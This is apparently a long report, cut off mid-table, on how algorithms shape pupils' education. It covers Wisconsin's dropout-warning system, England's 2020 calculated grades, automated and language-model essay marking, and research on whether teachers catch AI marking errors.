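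Acceleration had no clear effect on test scores, and it lowered pupils' marks in middle school. But it raised the chance of taking and passing geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points, including for Black and Hispanic pupils. This is partly because pupils who finish algebra a year early can also take geometry a year early. Most accelerated pupils had left the accelerated sequence by high school. The score opened the course to a fairer mix of children, but many of them probably needed more help to stay in it.

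### Flagging pupils in Wisconsin

An early warning system identifies students who may fail or drop out so that staff can help them, but it doesn't recommend a placement. Wisconsin's education department ran one, called DEWS, from 2012 to 2023. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of their middle school students, each labeled green, yellow or red. The model used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, family income and race, to predict whether the student would graduate from high school on time.

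*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders, aged about thirteen. On-time graduation rates were 97 per cent for pupils with a green label, 83 per cent for yellow and just under 70 per cent for red, so most pupils with a red label still graduated on time. The system ranked pupils fairly well. In pairs of one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, the first had the better score about 80 per cent of the time.

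Some of them may have graduated because the label brought them extra help, as it was meant to. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the line between yellow and red. Those on the red side were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2-point reduction to a gain of almost 12 points, so the label may have helped considerably or not at all.

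Schools could decide whether to look at the scores, and about two thirds of districts regularly did. The department advised attending to red-labelled pupils first. It did not prescribe what help to give them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A weak effect could therefore mean that the warnings were of little use, or that schools had little to offer the flagged pupils.

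Earlier experiments were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools, chosen at random, introduced an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but suspensions and low marks had not changed. Many schools had struggled to implement the system, and one year may be too short to affect graduation.

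### Did individual scores add to what schools knew?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on facts about individual pupils, schools and districts, and a second only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, school size and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11 per cent whom each model rated most at risk, the same share of pupils that usually received a red label.

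Of the pupils the individual model selected, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those the school-level model selected. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If a programme raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and school-level information could help direct money towards smaller classes or better buildings. It is also easier to collect and explain.

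The argument depends on help working equally well in both groups. About 39 per cent of the pupils selected by the individual model did not graduate on time, compared with 32 per cent of those selected by the school-level model, so the individual model identified roughly a fifth more of these pupils. If a programme kept a fixed share of future dropouts in school, individual scores would make it about a fifth more effective. But the pupils selected by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

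The school-level model also gives every pupil in the same environment the same score, so it misses a struggling child in a successful school. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this but note that such schools usually have more staff time for each struggling pupil. They also warn that their result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are and may not hold elsewhere. School-level information would be little help in choosing between two tracks for pupils in the same class, because it is the same for all of them.

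### Errors by race

Two concerns about race seem to contradict each other. A Black student in The Markup's *We're Not Living a “Predicted” Life* (2023) objects that the system labels White students "high risk" far less often, and that the label does nothing to motivate those who get it. But Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores overstated the risk for White pupils more than for others. In groups where 80 per cent of pupils graduated, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35 per cent for White pupils and 60 per cent for the rest. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have put White pupils ahead of others who needed help just as much.

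Both concerns can be valid. In 2019–20, 94 per cent of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75 per cent of Black students, so even an accurate system would give Black students a red label more often. It would also give a red label to a larger share of the Black students who go on to graduate than of the White students who do. Suppose that, in every racial group, 50 per cent of students with a red label graduate and 95 per cent of those without one do. If 40 of every 100 students in one group get a red label, 20 of those 40 graduate, as do 57 of the other 60, so 26 per cent of the group's graduates had a red label. In a group where only 10 of every 100 students get one, the figure is 6 per cent.

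Changing the scores to equalise false alarms could therefore leave some pupils without help they need. Which error is worse depends on what the label does. If the label brings tutoring, a false alarm mainly wastes resources, but if it leads teachers to expect less, a false alarm could harm a child who would have done well. The comparison at the line between yellow and red makes a large average fall in graduation unlikely, but it cannot rule out discouragement, or harm to pupils far from the line.

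Schools should also be careful with percentages, because the scores ranked pupils reasonably well but consistently understated their chance of graduating. A parent could easily have read that her child had a 35 per cent chance when the real chance was 80 per cent.

### What advisers know that a model does not

A model can use only what someone has recorded. A teacher or adviser may know that a student's family has lost its home, or that she is at college only because her father insists. If such circumstances affect how well the student does, the teacher or adviser could improve on the model's advice, or choose help that the model could not have suggested.

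In a 2016 trial, Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 new students to standard advisers or to a small group of specially trained ones. The trained advisers could see a risk rating for each student in their software. They also reviewed degree plans regularly and decided for themselves what to suggest. Each had about 150 students, roughly half the usual number.

After six years, the graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher among students with the trained advisers. The trial tested the whole programme, so the gain could have come from the alerts, the smaller caseloads or the advisers themselves, and a school that buys only the software can't count on the same gain. None of the ten other institutions that tried the programme had a significant positive result, and many could not keep enough advisers.

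Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied what the advisers contributed. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's result.
- The adviser chose it because of information that the algorithm lacked.
- It helps this student more than it would help someone to whom that information did not apply.

One student, for example, had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. That timetable would have been little help to most other students.

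The advisers had recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used at each meeting. For each kind, the researchers tested whether its use was related to students' later results once the recorded data were taken into account. In symbols, A is the intervention, Y the later result and X the recorded data. The hypothesis they tried to reject was

A is independent of Y, given X

The test has four steps:

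1. Pair students whose recorded data are nearly identical.
2. Swap the interventions within each pair at random, with a probability of one half, and repeat this to create K artificial datasets.
3. Measure how well the interventions match the later results in the real data and in each artificial dataset.
4. Count the artificial datasets that match better than the real one. If there are J of them, the p-value is (J + 1) / (K + 1).

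If the advisers' choices contained no information beyond the records, swapping those choices between similar students should make no systematic difference. The researchers also ran the test in the opposite direction, because advisers may give the most help to students who are about to do badly.

Five kinds of intervention passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with high marks, and recommending a schedule with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about slow progress and asking a student to make an appointment were all associated with lower marks. The estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly expert comes from these five kinds, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded, or 67 per cent. It counts every use of the five kinds, not interventions that researchers individually judged to be expert.

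### Why the test is not proof

If advisers use outside information to choose actions that help, those actions will be related to later results among students with similar records, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. Passing the test is therefore necessary for expert targeting but not sufficient, because other things can produce the same relationship.

A student who asks for next term's schedule probably already intends to return, so the adviser's recommendation may have made no difference. When students who receive a warning get lower marks, the adviser may have noticed that they were in trouble, or the warning may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on actions, results and records alone cannot be used to distinguish between such explanations, by constructing two causal models that produce identical data, one with expert targeting and one without.

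They therefore also read the advisers' notes. One adviser let a student postpone a difficult mathematics course until the summer. Another student wanted a break from mathematics but needed the credits, and the adviser strongly encouraged the student to take mathematics anyway. It is plausible from these notes that advisers used what students told them, but the notes cannot show how either student would have done with different advice.

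The study may overstate how much the advisers knew that a model could not, for two reasons. First, the test compared students on their data at enrolment, such as high school marks, and not on their later university results. An adviser could therefore pass the test by reacting to last term's poor marks, which an up-to-date model would also have had. Second, of the 166 reasons in the notes for asking students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, most often missed appointments or a failure to book one, which software could easily record.

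The researchers had no access to the risk ratings that advisers saw, so they cannot say how often advisers departed from an alert or whether they were right to. In the published abstract, Schechtman and colleagues also report that one advising style drew out more about students' lives and was associated with better graduation rates, which suggests that advisers differ in how much they find out.

Extra information also does not guarantee fairer decisions. Schechtman and colleagues cite research in which child welfare staff reduced racial disparities by departing from an algorithm's scores. But they also cite a study in which Kentucky judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

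A primary school teacher sees a pupil almost every day and probably knows more about her than a college adviser knows about a student. But the advisers mostly used what they knew to choose help for the coming term, and could change that help at the next meeting. A teacher who overrides placement advice must judge how a child will develop over several years. To find out whether such overrides help, a school would have to record the system's recommendation, the teacher's decision and reasons, and the pupil's later results.

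## What have automated marking and calculated grades shown about human review?

The government cancelled England's 2020 exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which decide university places, and GCSEs, which pupils take at sixteen. That summer, a statistical model overrode the grades teachers had given, and schools had to accept the results, unlike advisers at Georgia State University, who could ignore a student's risk rating. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out how the exams regulator and the exam boards calculated the grades.

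### Grades from a school's past results

For every student and subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought the student would have got in the exam. They also ranked the students within each grade. The exam boards then worked out the results in four steps:

1. They took the grades that earlier students at the same school had got in the subject.
2. They adjusted that distribution if this year's students had better or worse earlier exam results than those before them.
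3. They handed out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, starting from the top.
4. If a school had fewer than 15 students in the subject, counting the current entry and the past data, they gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

In simplified form, the calculation for each grade was

predicted share = past share + (share expected from this year's students' earlier results − share expected from past students' earlier results)

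In larger groups, the ranking therefore affected the result, but the teacher's grade did not. A hypothetical class of 20 at a school with weak past results shows this.

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Adjustment, percentage points | +2 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Predicted share | 2% | 8% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Calculated grades for 20 students | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
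| Teachers' grades | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The best student in a class of 20 has excellent earlier results, which give her a 40 per cent chance of an A*. That adds 2 percentage points to the class's predicted share of A*s, or 0.4 of a student, which rounds to zero. She gets an A because nobody at her school got an A* before her. At a school where a fifth of students usually get an A*, the top four in a class of the same size would get one. In her class, 12 students receive a lower grade than their teachers gave them, even if the teachers were right about all of them.

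Ofqual had good reason not to simply accept the teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with a strict teacher would have lost out. Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings because research suggests teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

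When tested in advance on 2019 results, the model predicted more than 90 per cent of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. In 2020, 96.4 per cent of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's or one grade away, but about 39 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's. The 96.4 per cent includes grades that were one below the teacher's, and a drop of one grade can lose a student a university place.

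The regulator also compared results across social groups and found no evidence that the method had introduced bias. Group averages could not reveal the problem in the example, which affects an unusually able student at a school with weak results. The exemption for small groups created another inequality. Relying on teachers made sense for these groups because no model can reliably predict the grades of a handful of students, but it meant that students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' optimistic grades.

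### Appeals and the reversal

Before the results came out, Ofqual (2020) told students that all teachers' grades would go through this process. Students could not appeal against their teacher's grade or ranking, but their school could appeal against the calculated result, mainly on the grounds that the exam board had used the wrong data or made a procedural error. This would not have helped the student in the example, because the board had used the right data and followed the procedure. Students unhappy with a grade could take an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year.

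The A-level results came out on 13 August, and the government abandoned the calculated grades four days later, after protests. According to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), students then received the teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if it was higher. Like the Dutch rule that only raises advice, this protected students from grades that were too low but did not correct grades that were too high. After the change, at least 13.9 per cent of A-level grades were an A*, the figure the regulator had called implausible.

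Scotland had reversed its results six days before England did. Its exam authority had also used schools' past results to adjust teachers' grades, and had changed about a quarter of them, nearly all downwards. The changes lowered the pass rate in Highers, the exams for university entrance, by about 15 percentage points among students from the most deprived areas and 7 points among those from the least deprived. The Scottish government restored the grades that had been lowered and let the few increases stand.

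In both countries, teachers gave their judgement before the calculation and nobody looked at individual students afterwards. The only way to correct a wrong grade was to give up the whole method. A model that recommends tracks could cause the same problem if it uses the past results of a child's primary school, since an able child at a weak school would again be rated lower because of earlier pupils' results.

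### Dividing the marking between people and machines

Automated marking predates chatbots and, unlike the 2020 model, uses the students' work. Developers usually collect thousands of answers marked by people, then fit a model that predicts the human mark from features such as spelling, sentence structure and vocabulary. Exam authorities combine these models with human markers in several ways.

| Design | Who decides the mark | Example |
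|---|---|---|
| Machine as second marker | A person and a machine both mark every essay | Massachusetts, grade 10 |
| Machine first, uncertain answers to people | The machine, unless software flags the answer | Texas |
| Random human checks | The machine, while people also mark a sample | Massachusetts, grades 3 to 8 |
| Review on request | The machine, until someone asks for a person | Texas, after the results |
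| Machine as a check on human markers | A person | A use that England's regulator supports |

The Massachusetts rules come from *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page by the state's education department (DESE). People still mark all the shorter written answers in Massachusetts.

Texas runs the best documented automated marking system. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) covers nearly 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and writing tests, from third grade to high school. The engine alone marked 71.8 per cent of them, and people marked the other 28.2 per cent. Software randomly selected about 10 per cent of answers for human marking. It selected others because they contained many words missing from the training answers, or because their scores looked odd for their length. The largest group had low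 confidence values, meaning a second model had estimated a relatively low chance that a human marker would agree with the engine.

Because the human markers did not see the engine's score, they could not simply approve it, as a teacher who receives a recommendation can. Their own score became final. No human was involved in marking the other answers.

The engine automatically gave a zero to essays of fewer than nine words, essays copied mostly from the reading passage, and a few other types. These essays, about 10 per cent of the total and almost 16 per cent in third grade, could never reach a person. Many of the zeros were surely deserved, but the random check skipped these essays, so it could not have found any child who had unfairly received one.

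### How well do the marks agree?

Texas Education Agency used three measures to compare the engine with people:

- **Exact agreement** is the percentage of answers that receive the same mark from both.
- **Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) is 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random). Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.
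- **Standardised mean difference** is the difference between the two average marks, divided by the spread of the marks.

On short answers, the engine's rate of exact agreement with a person was supposed to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people, and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) no more than 0.10 below theirs. On total essay marks, it needed a QWK of at least 0.70. For both short answers and essays, the engine's average could differ from the human average by at most 0.15.

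All the questions passed in the random sample. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1 per cent of the time on average, while two people matched each other 84.8 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the disagreements in the human scores.

The essay results were weaker than a pass suggests. Markers give up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for grammar and spelling. The engine matched the human total for ideas in 49 to 59 per cent of essays, depending on the grade, and was at least two points off in 7 to 13 per cent. It still passed because there was no minimum for exact agreement on these totals. Human markers often disagree too. When two people marked the same essay for ideas on the underlying scale of 0 to 3, they gave the same mark 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

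A machine could comfortably meet both of the Texas standards for essays without ever matching the human mark. In an invented example, people mark 700 essays and give every mark from 0 to 6 equally often. The machine's marks are always exactly one point off, too high for half the essays and too low for the other half. Exact agreement is zero, but the average marks are identical and the QWK is 0.86.

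These measures also treat the human mark as correct. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's regulator, argues that agreement with human markers is not enough to show that marks are valid. An engine can learn markers' biases along with their standards. It can also agree with them for the wrong reasons, for example by rewarding long words, which pupils could learn to exploit.

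### Do the uncertain answers reach a person?

Sending low-confidence answers to people clearly helped in Texas. The engine matched the human score on only 72.5 per cent of the short answers flagged this way. People also found these answers hard, as two human markers agreed on 78.9 per cent of them, fewer than usual.

The method still misses most disagreements. Of 1,000 short answers, the engine and a person would disagree on about 129. About 180 answers would have low confidence values, including about 50 of the disagreements. The software would have predicted agreement on the other 79, and the random check would catch about eight of those. Many of the rest would be close calls on which two people might also differ. But a school that reviews only the cases its software marks as uncertain should expect to miss many that a person would have decided differently.

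An engine also has to be trained on marked answers to the questions it will mark. In 2024, New Hampshire went back to human marking for a year because teachers had helped write new essay questions and there were no marked answers to train the engine on (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The state planned to use that year's human marks to train the engine for later years.

### Review on request in Texas

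Texas parents and school districts can ask for a person to mark a test again. The review costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises, and the score cannot fall. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35 per cent received higher scores. Across the state, the scores of nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 reviewed tests (28 per cent) had changed by late July.

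That figure is not the engine's error rate, because districts chose tests that they expected to gain and some requests concerned answers that people had marked in the first place. Ordinary disagreement between markers also produces many increases if scores can only go up. In the 2024 data, the engine and people gave different totals for ideas in almost half of all essays, but their averages were nearly equal. Re-marking randomly chosen essays would therefore raise more than a fifth of those totals. In July 2025, a Texas court rejected a lawsuit by several districts, reasoning similarly that a second mark shows whether a person and the engine agree, but not which of them is right.

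Careful selection by the districts seems unlikely to account for the large increases in third-grade scores. About 85 per cent of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas scored higher on review, nearly 40 per cent of them by at least 4 points out of 10. Across the state, about 70 per cent of reviewed third-grade tests rose. The state education agency gave no specific explanation for these increases.

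Superintendents had been suspicious of the engine since its introduction, when 45 to 50 per cent of Dallas students, depending on the grade, scored zero on written answers, according to NBC DFW. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing, told the court that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. The state had also redesigned the test to include many more written answers, so the zeros alone do not show that the engine was at fault.

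A higher score after human review can change a pupil's placement. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 reviewed tests came back higher, and seven students went from failing to passing English, some of whom no longer had to take a remedial course. The district had taken the financial risk, and the principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have put up $50 themselves. A right to human review can therefore favour richer families, much as the freedom to refuse a school's advice favours educated families in Germany.

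Reviews also affect whole schools, because Texas rates schools by their results. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores after a review in December 2025. In 2024, the state had hired almost 10,000 fewer markers than the year before and saved about $9.8 million. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy in Austin, told the newspaper that he worries most about monitoring over time, because people stop checking.

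A review that covers everyone does not depend on families requesting it. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 Texas students had gained credit after experts reviewed typed answers of a word or short phrase. Fixed rules, rather than the engine, had determined which of these answers counted as correct. The experts might accept "ferst" for "first", for example. Scores improved on only 1.7 per cent of the tests reviewed, but no family had to pay or complain.

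### How a teacher found the error in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, a technical fault in AI marking gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts. A Lowell elementary school teacher compared her pupils' essays with their preliminary scores and noticed that some scores seemed wrong. The district's assistant superintendent marked three of the essays again. She told Boston.com that two scores were off by one or two points and that the third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). The testing company then had the affected essays marked again before families received their full reports in the autumn.

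People had also marked 10 per cent of the essays as a check. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, that sample of some 75,000 essays included about 140 of them, or fewer than two in every thousand. Markers differ by a couple of points far more often than that, even without a fault. A check of this size can show that an engine has become too strict overall, but a rare fault hardly changes the averages.

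The teacher had three advantages over the statistical check. She knew what her pupils could write, she could see the essay next to the score, and the state gave districts several weeks to report problems. A teacher who receives only a recommended track for a pupil still knows what the pupil can do, but lacks the other two advantages.

### England's rule against AI as sole marker

Exam boards in England may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual, the exams regulator, told them so in September 2023, partly because its rules require human judgement in marking (Ofqual, 2024). The rules define an assessor as "a person", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Ofqual was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It does allow exam boards to use AI to support and check human markers.

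The ban on AI as sole marker does not cover computer marking by fixed rules or the statistical models that exam boards use to support decisions, because the regulator does not count these as AI. The 2020 grade calculation was probably not AI by that definition either, so the ban would not have prevented it.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation. But its approach "remains the same", according to the announcement reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. Six months earlier, Williamson had concluded that the evidence did not support AI marking of important exams in general. Exam boards would need evidence for each qualification, and more of it where AI has more influence on the result. The regulator has not settled how much human involvement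 is enough. The EU has no such ban but classes grading systems as high-risk.

The e-assessment industry wants to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91 per cent of the time across tens of thousands of answers and passed uncertain ones to people. It also points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, which is a fair argument against treating human marks as perfect. But the association does not say what kind of answers they were, and 91 per cent agreement could be excellent for essays and poor for one-word answers.

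### Language models as markers

A language model can mark a new question from written instructions, without thousands of marked answers to learn from. With one, New Hampshire would not have needed its year of human marking.

Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash on photographs of university students' handwritten work. Each model decided which items on the instructor's marking scheme, such as a correct intermediate step, applied to an answer. The instructors had also marked the same answers.

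| Question | Items in the scheme | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in an iterative solution | 6 | 95% | 87% | 96% |
| Steady state of a Markov process | 7 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Hessian matrix | 9 | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Projection of a vector (exam) | 5 | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Motion of a rigid body (exam) | 7 | 92% | 88% | 93% |

The percentages are for single items. If a model marks 89 per cent of items correctly and its mistakes are independent, it marks only 56 per cent of five-item answers fully correctly. The real figure is probably higher, because several mistakes often come from the same bad photograph. Misread handwriting caused 87 per cent of Gemini's errors. When the model could not read an answer, it sometimes invented a correct one, and it wrongly gave credit two and a half times as often as it wrongly withheld it. Levine and colleagues consider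 the model good enough for practice exercises but not for important exams.

They also cite a study of GPT-5 on a calculus exam, in which a more reliable procedure required people to review 70 per cent of the items. With that much review, the machine saves much less work than its accuracy on the remaining 30 per cent would suggest.

Results were worse for essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT, which the article does not identify, marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four different prompts. On average, the overall marks were fairly close to the human ones, but one essay's marks differed by 40 points out of 100. ChatGPT tended to mark weak essays higher than people had, and strong essays lower.

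Such a pattern would matter for placement even if the average mark were exactly right. A school that used these marks would underrate its strongest pupils and might recommend too low a level of schooling for them and too high a level for its weakest pupils. But 50 essays by university students are weak evidence about children's writing, and the original markers could have been wrong about some of them. Another version of the model might do better.

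Using confidence to decide which marks people should check may be harder with language models than with the Texas engine. Williamson notes that language models' confidence measures do not necessarily match their real accuracy, and that the models may mark the same answer differently on different occasions. Levine and colleagues had hoped to use differences between strict and lenient models to identify doubtful marks, but found no consistent differences of that kind. A school could still check a random sample, which requires no confidence measure.

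### Reviewing a draft instead of marking blind

Teachers who use such tools usually see the machine's mark before they form their own, unlike the human markers in Texas. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built a tool that could mark his students' work and return it without his involvement. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes how a student thanked him for an encouraging comment that he had neither written nor read. The comment was accurate, but he removed the automatic return in April 2026. He now checks every draft against the student's work and the marking scheme before he sends it. Some teachers may be less careful, and an experiment in Greece has tested what teachers do when the suggested mark is wrong.

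Swanson's students also act as a check. The tool has occasionally taken off points for work it missed, mostly because a screenshot was cut off or the writing was too faint, and he gave the points back when students came to him. He finds that they readily tell him when the AI is wrong but would not say the same about his own marking. This is one teacher's experience with everyday assignments, where a student can point to the line the tool missed. A pupil who thinks a recommended track is too low has no comparable evidence to show.

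## Do teachers correct wrong AI advice, and what helps them to?

A teacher's right to reject AI advice protects pupils only if she notices when the advice is wrong. People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to miss problems that a system has not flagged and to follow wrong advice. Researchers have found it in aviation and in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The research on teachers is newer and consists mostly of short experiments on marking and prediction, not school placement.

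### The same wrong mark under two labels

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) surveyed 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was three points too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion three points too lenient. The survey randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

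The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who raised the 5 to a 7 for work that deserved an 8 would have a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

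With a harsh mark, the gap was 22 per cent larger under the AI label (an adjusted difference of 0.30 on a gap of 1.38). The adjustment allows for subject, county and characteristics such as age and experience. Without it, the difference was 0.20, or about 14 per cent. With a lenient mark, the gap did not differ significantly between the labels. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of both groups together found that the label's effect did differ between them.

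An extra 0.30 points is a tenth of the original three-point error. Under either label, teachers who saw a harsh mark were still off from the fair mark by about half the original error, even though they could count the correct answers. Those who saw a lenient mark were still off by over 60 per cent of it. Some of this gap may have been deliberate, because a teacher may give marks for effort or hesitate to give a struggling child a 2. One teacher asked in a comment how to mark a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it cannot show how much of the remaining gap came from the suggestion.

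Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because strictness made the AI seem competent. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the source of the mark only after entering their own, so those who had kept a low mark may have rated its source more highly to justify their decision. The researchers also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the AI label raised perceived ability.

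The effect was significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among the others. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as saying that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. Her claim is stronger than the results support, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't really differ, and some of the confidence intervals overlap. But a wrong mark clearly did influence teachers who felt confident with technology.

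If the same pattern holds for placement, teachers would be slower to correct an AI's under-recommendation than a colleague's. Nobody has tested that.

### What one invented pupil cannot show

Errors in real advice may be harder to notice than those in the Greek task, because nobody gives a teacher a list showing which parts of a placement recommendation are wrong. But the teachers in the Greek task also had less reason to take care, since no real child would receive the mark, and half of them finished the whole survey in about seven minutes or less. They knew nothing else about the pupil, while a primary school teacher can compare a surprisingly low recommendation with a year or more of the child's work.

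Each teacher also saw only one suggested mark, so none could learn that the AI was often too strict. Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiment measured only how much worse teachers do when they defer more to a mistaken AI. Teachers who defer more may do better when the AI is right and they would have made a mistake.

Two registered follow-up trials should fill some of these gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same three researchers planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short reason. Some of the AI marks would be accurate and others not. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work under different pupils' names. Some would work alone, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with an assistant set up to be either fair or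 harsh. Both trials' planned end dates had passed by early December 2026, but no results had appeared.

Teachers who used an AI marking tool with their own classes seem to have been more sceptical. In a small classroom pilot reported in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers valued the tool's written comments, questioned its marks and did not treat either as final. The pilot covered only one tool, though, and a sceptical teacher can still miss a particular error.

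### Rejecting good advice

Teachers can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too little. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through an online service to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by mentioning specific effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 gave a verdict on each example, and the researchers chose the examples so that it was right in 16 of every 20.

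| Percentage of judgements | No AI | AI's verdict | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall, tutors | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| Correct overall, others | 71 | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, tutors | 52 | 66 | 75 |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, others | 54 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong when the AI was right, tutors | 25 | 21 | 16 |
| Wrong when the AI was right, others | 22 | 13 | 12 |

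People did somewhat better with AI help than without it, but they would have scored 80 per cent by copying every verdict. Tutors rejected the verdicts more often than the other participants. When the AI gave only a verdict, tutors got more answers right than the others where it was wrong (about 0.4 per 20 examples), but fewer where it was right (about 1.2 per 20). Tutors also did no better than the others without AI, so their training gave them little reason to overrule it. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and a teacher who has taught a child for years might have better grounds to disagree.

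Chen and colleagues' overall result is typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one of the studies, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with AI help 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and people with AI help 90 per cent.

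Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so they probably now outperform people working alone on more tasks, which would make the hotel-review pattern more common. We don't know which pattern applies to placement, because nobody has compared how well teachers and models predict the track a pupil could complete.

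### Why an override rate proves little

A school might report that teachers override 11 per cent of AI recommendations as evidence that they check them. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong, and teachers override 22. Suppose also that whenever they override a wrong recommendation, they choose the right level. The number of correct placements is then

160 − (right recommendations overridden) + (wrong recommendations overridden)

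| 22 overrides out of 200 | Of wrong recommendations | Of right recommendations | Correct placements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
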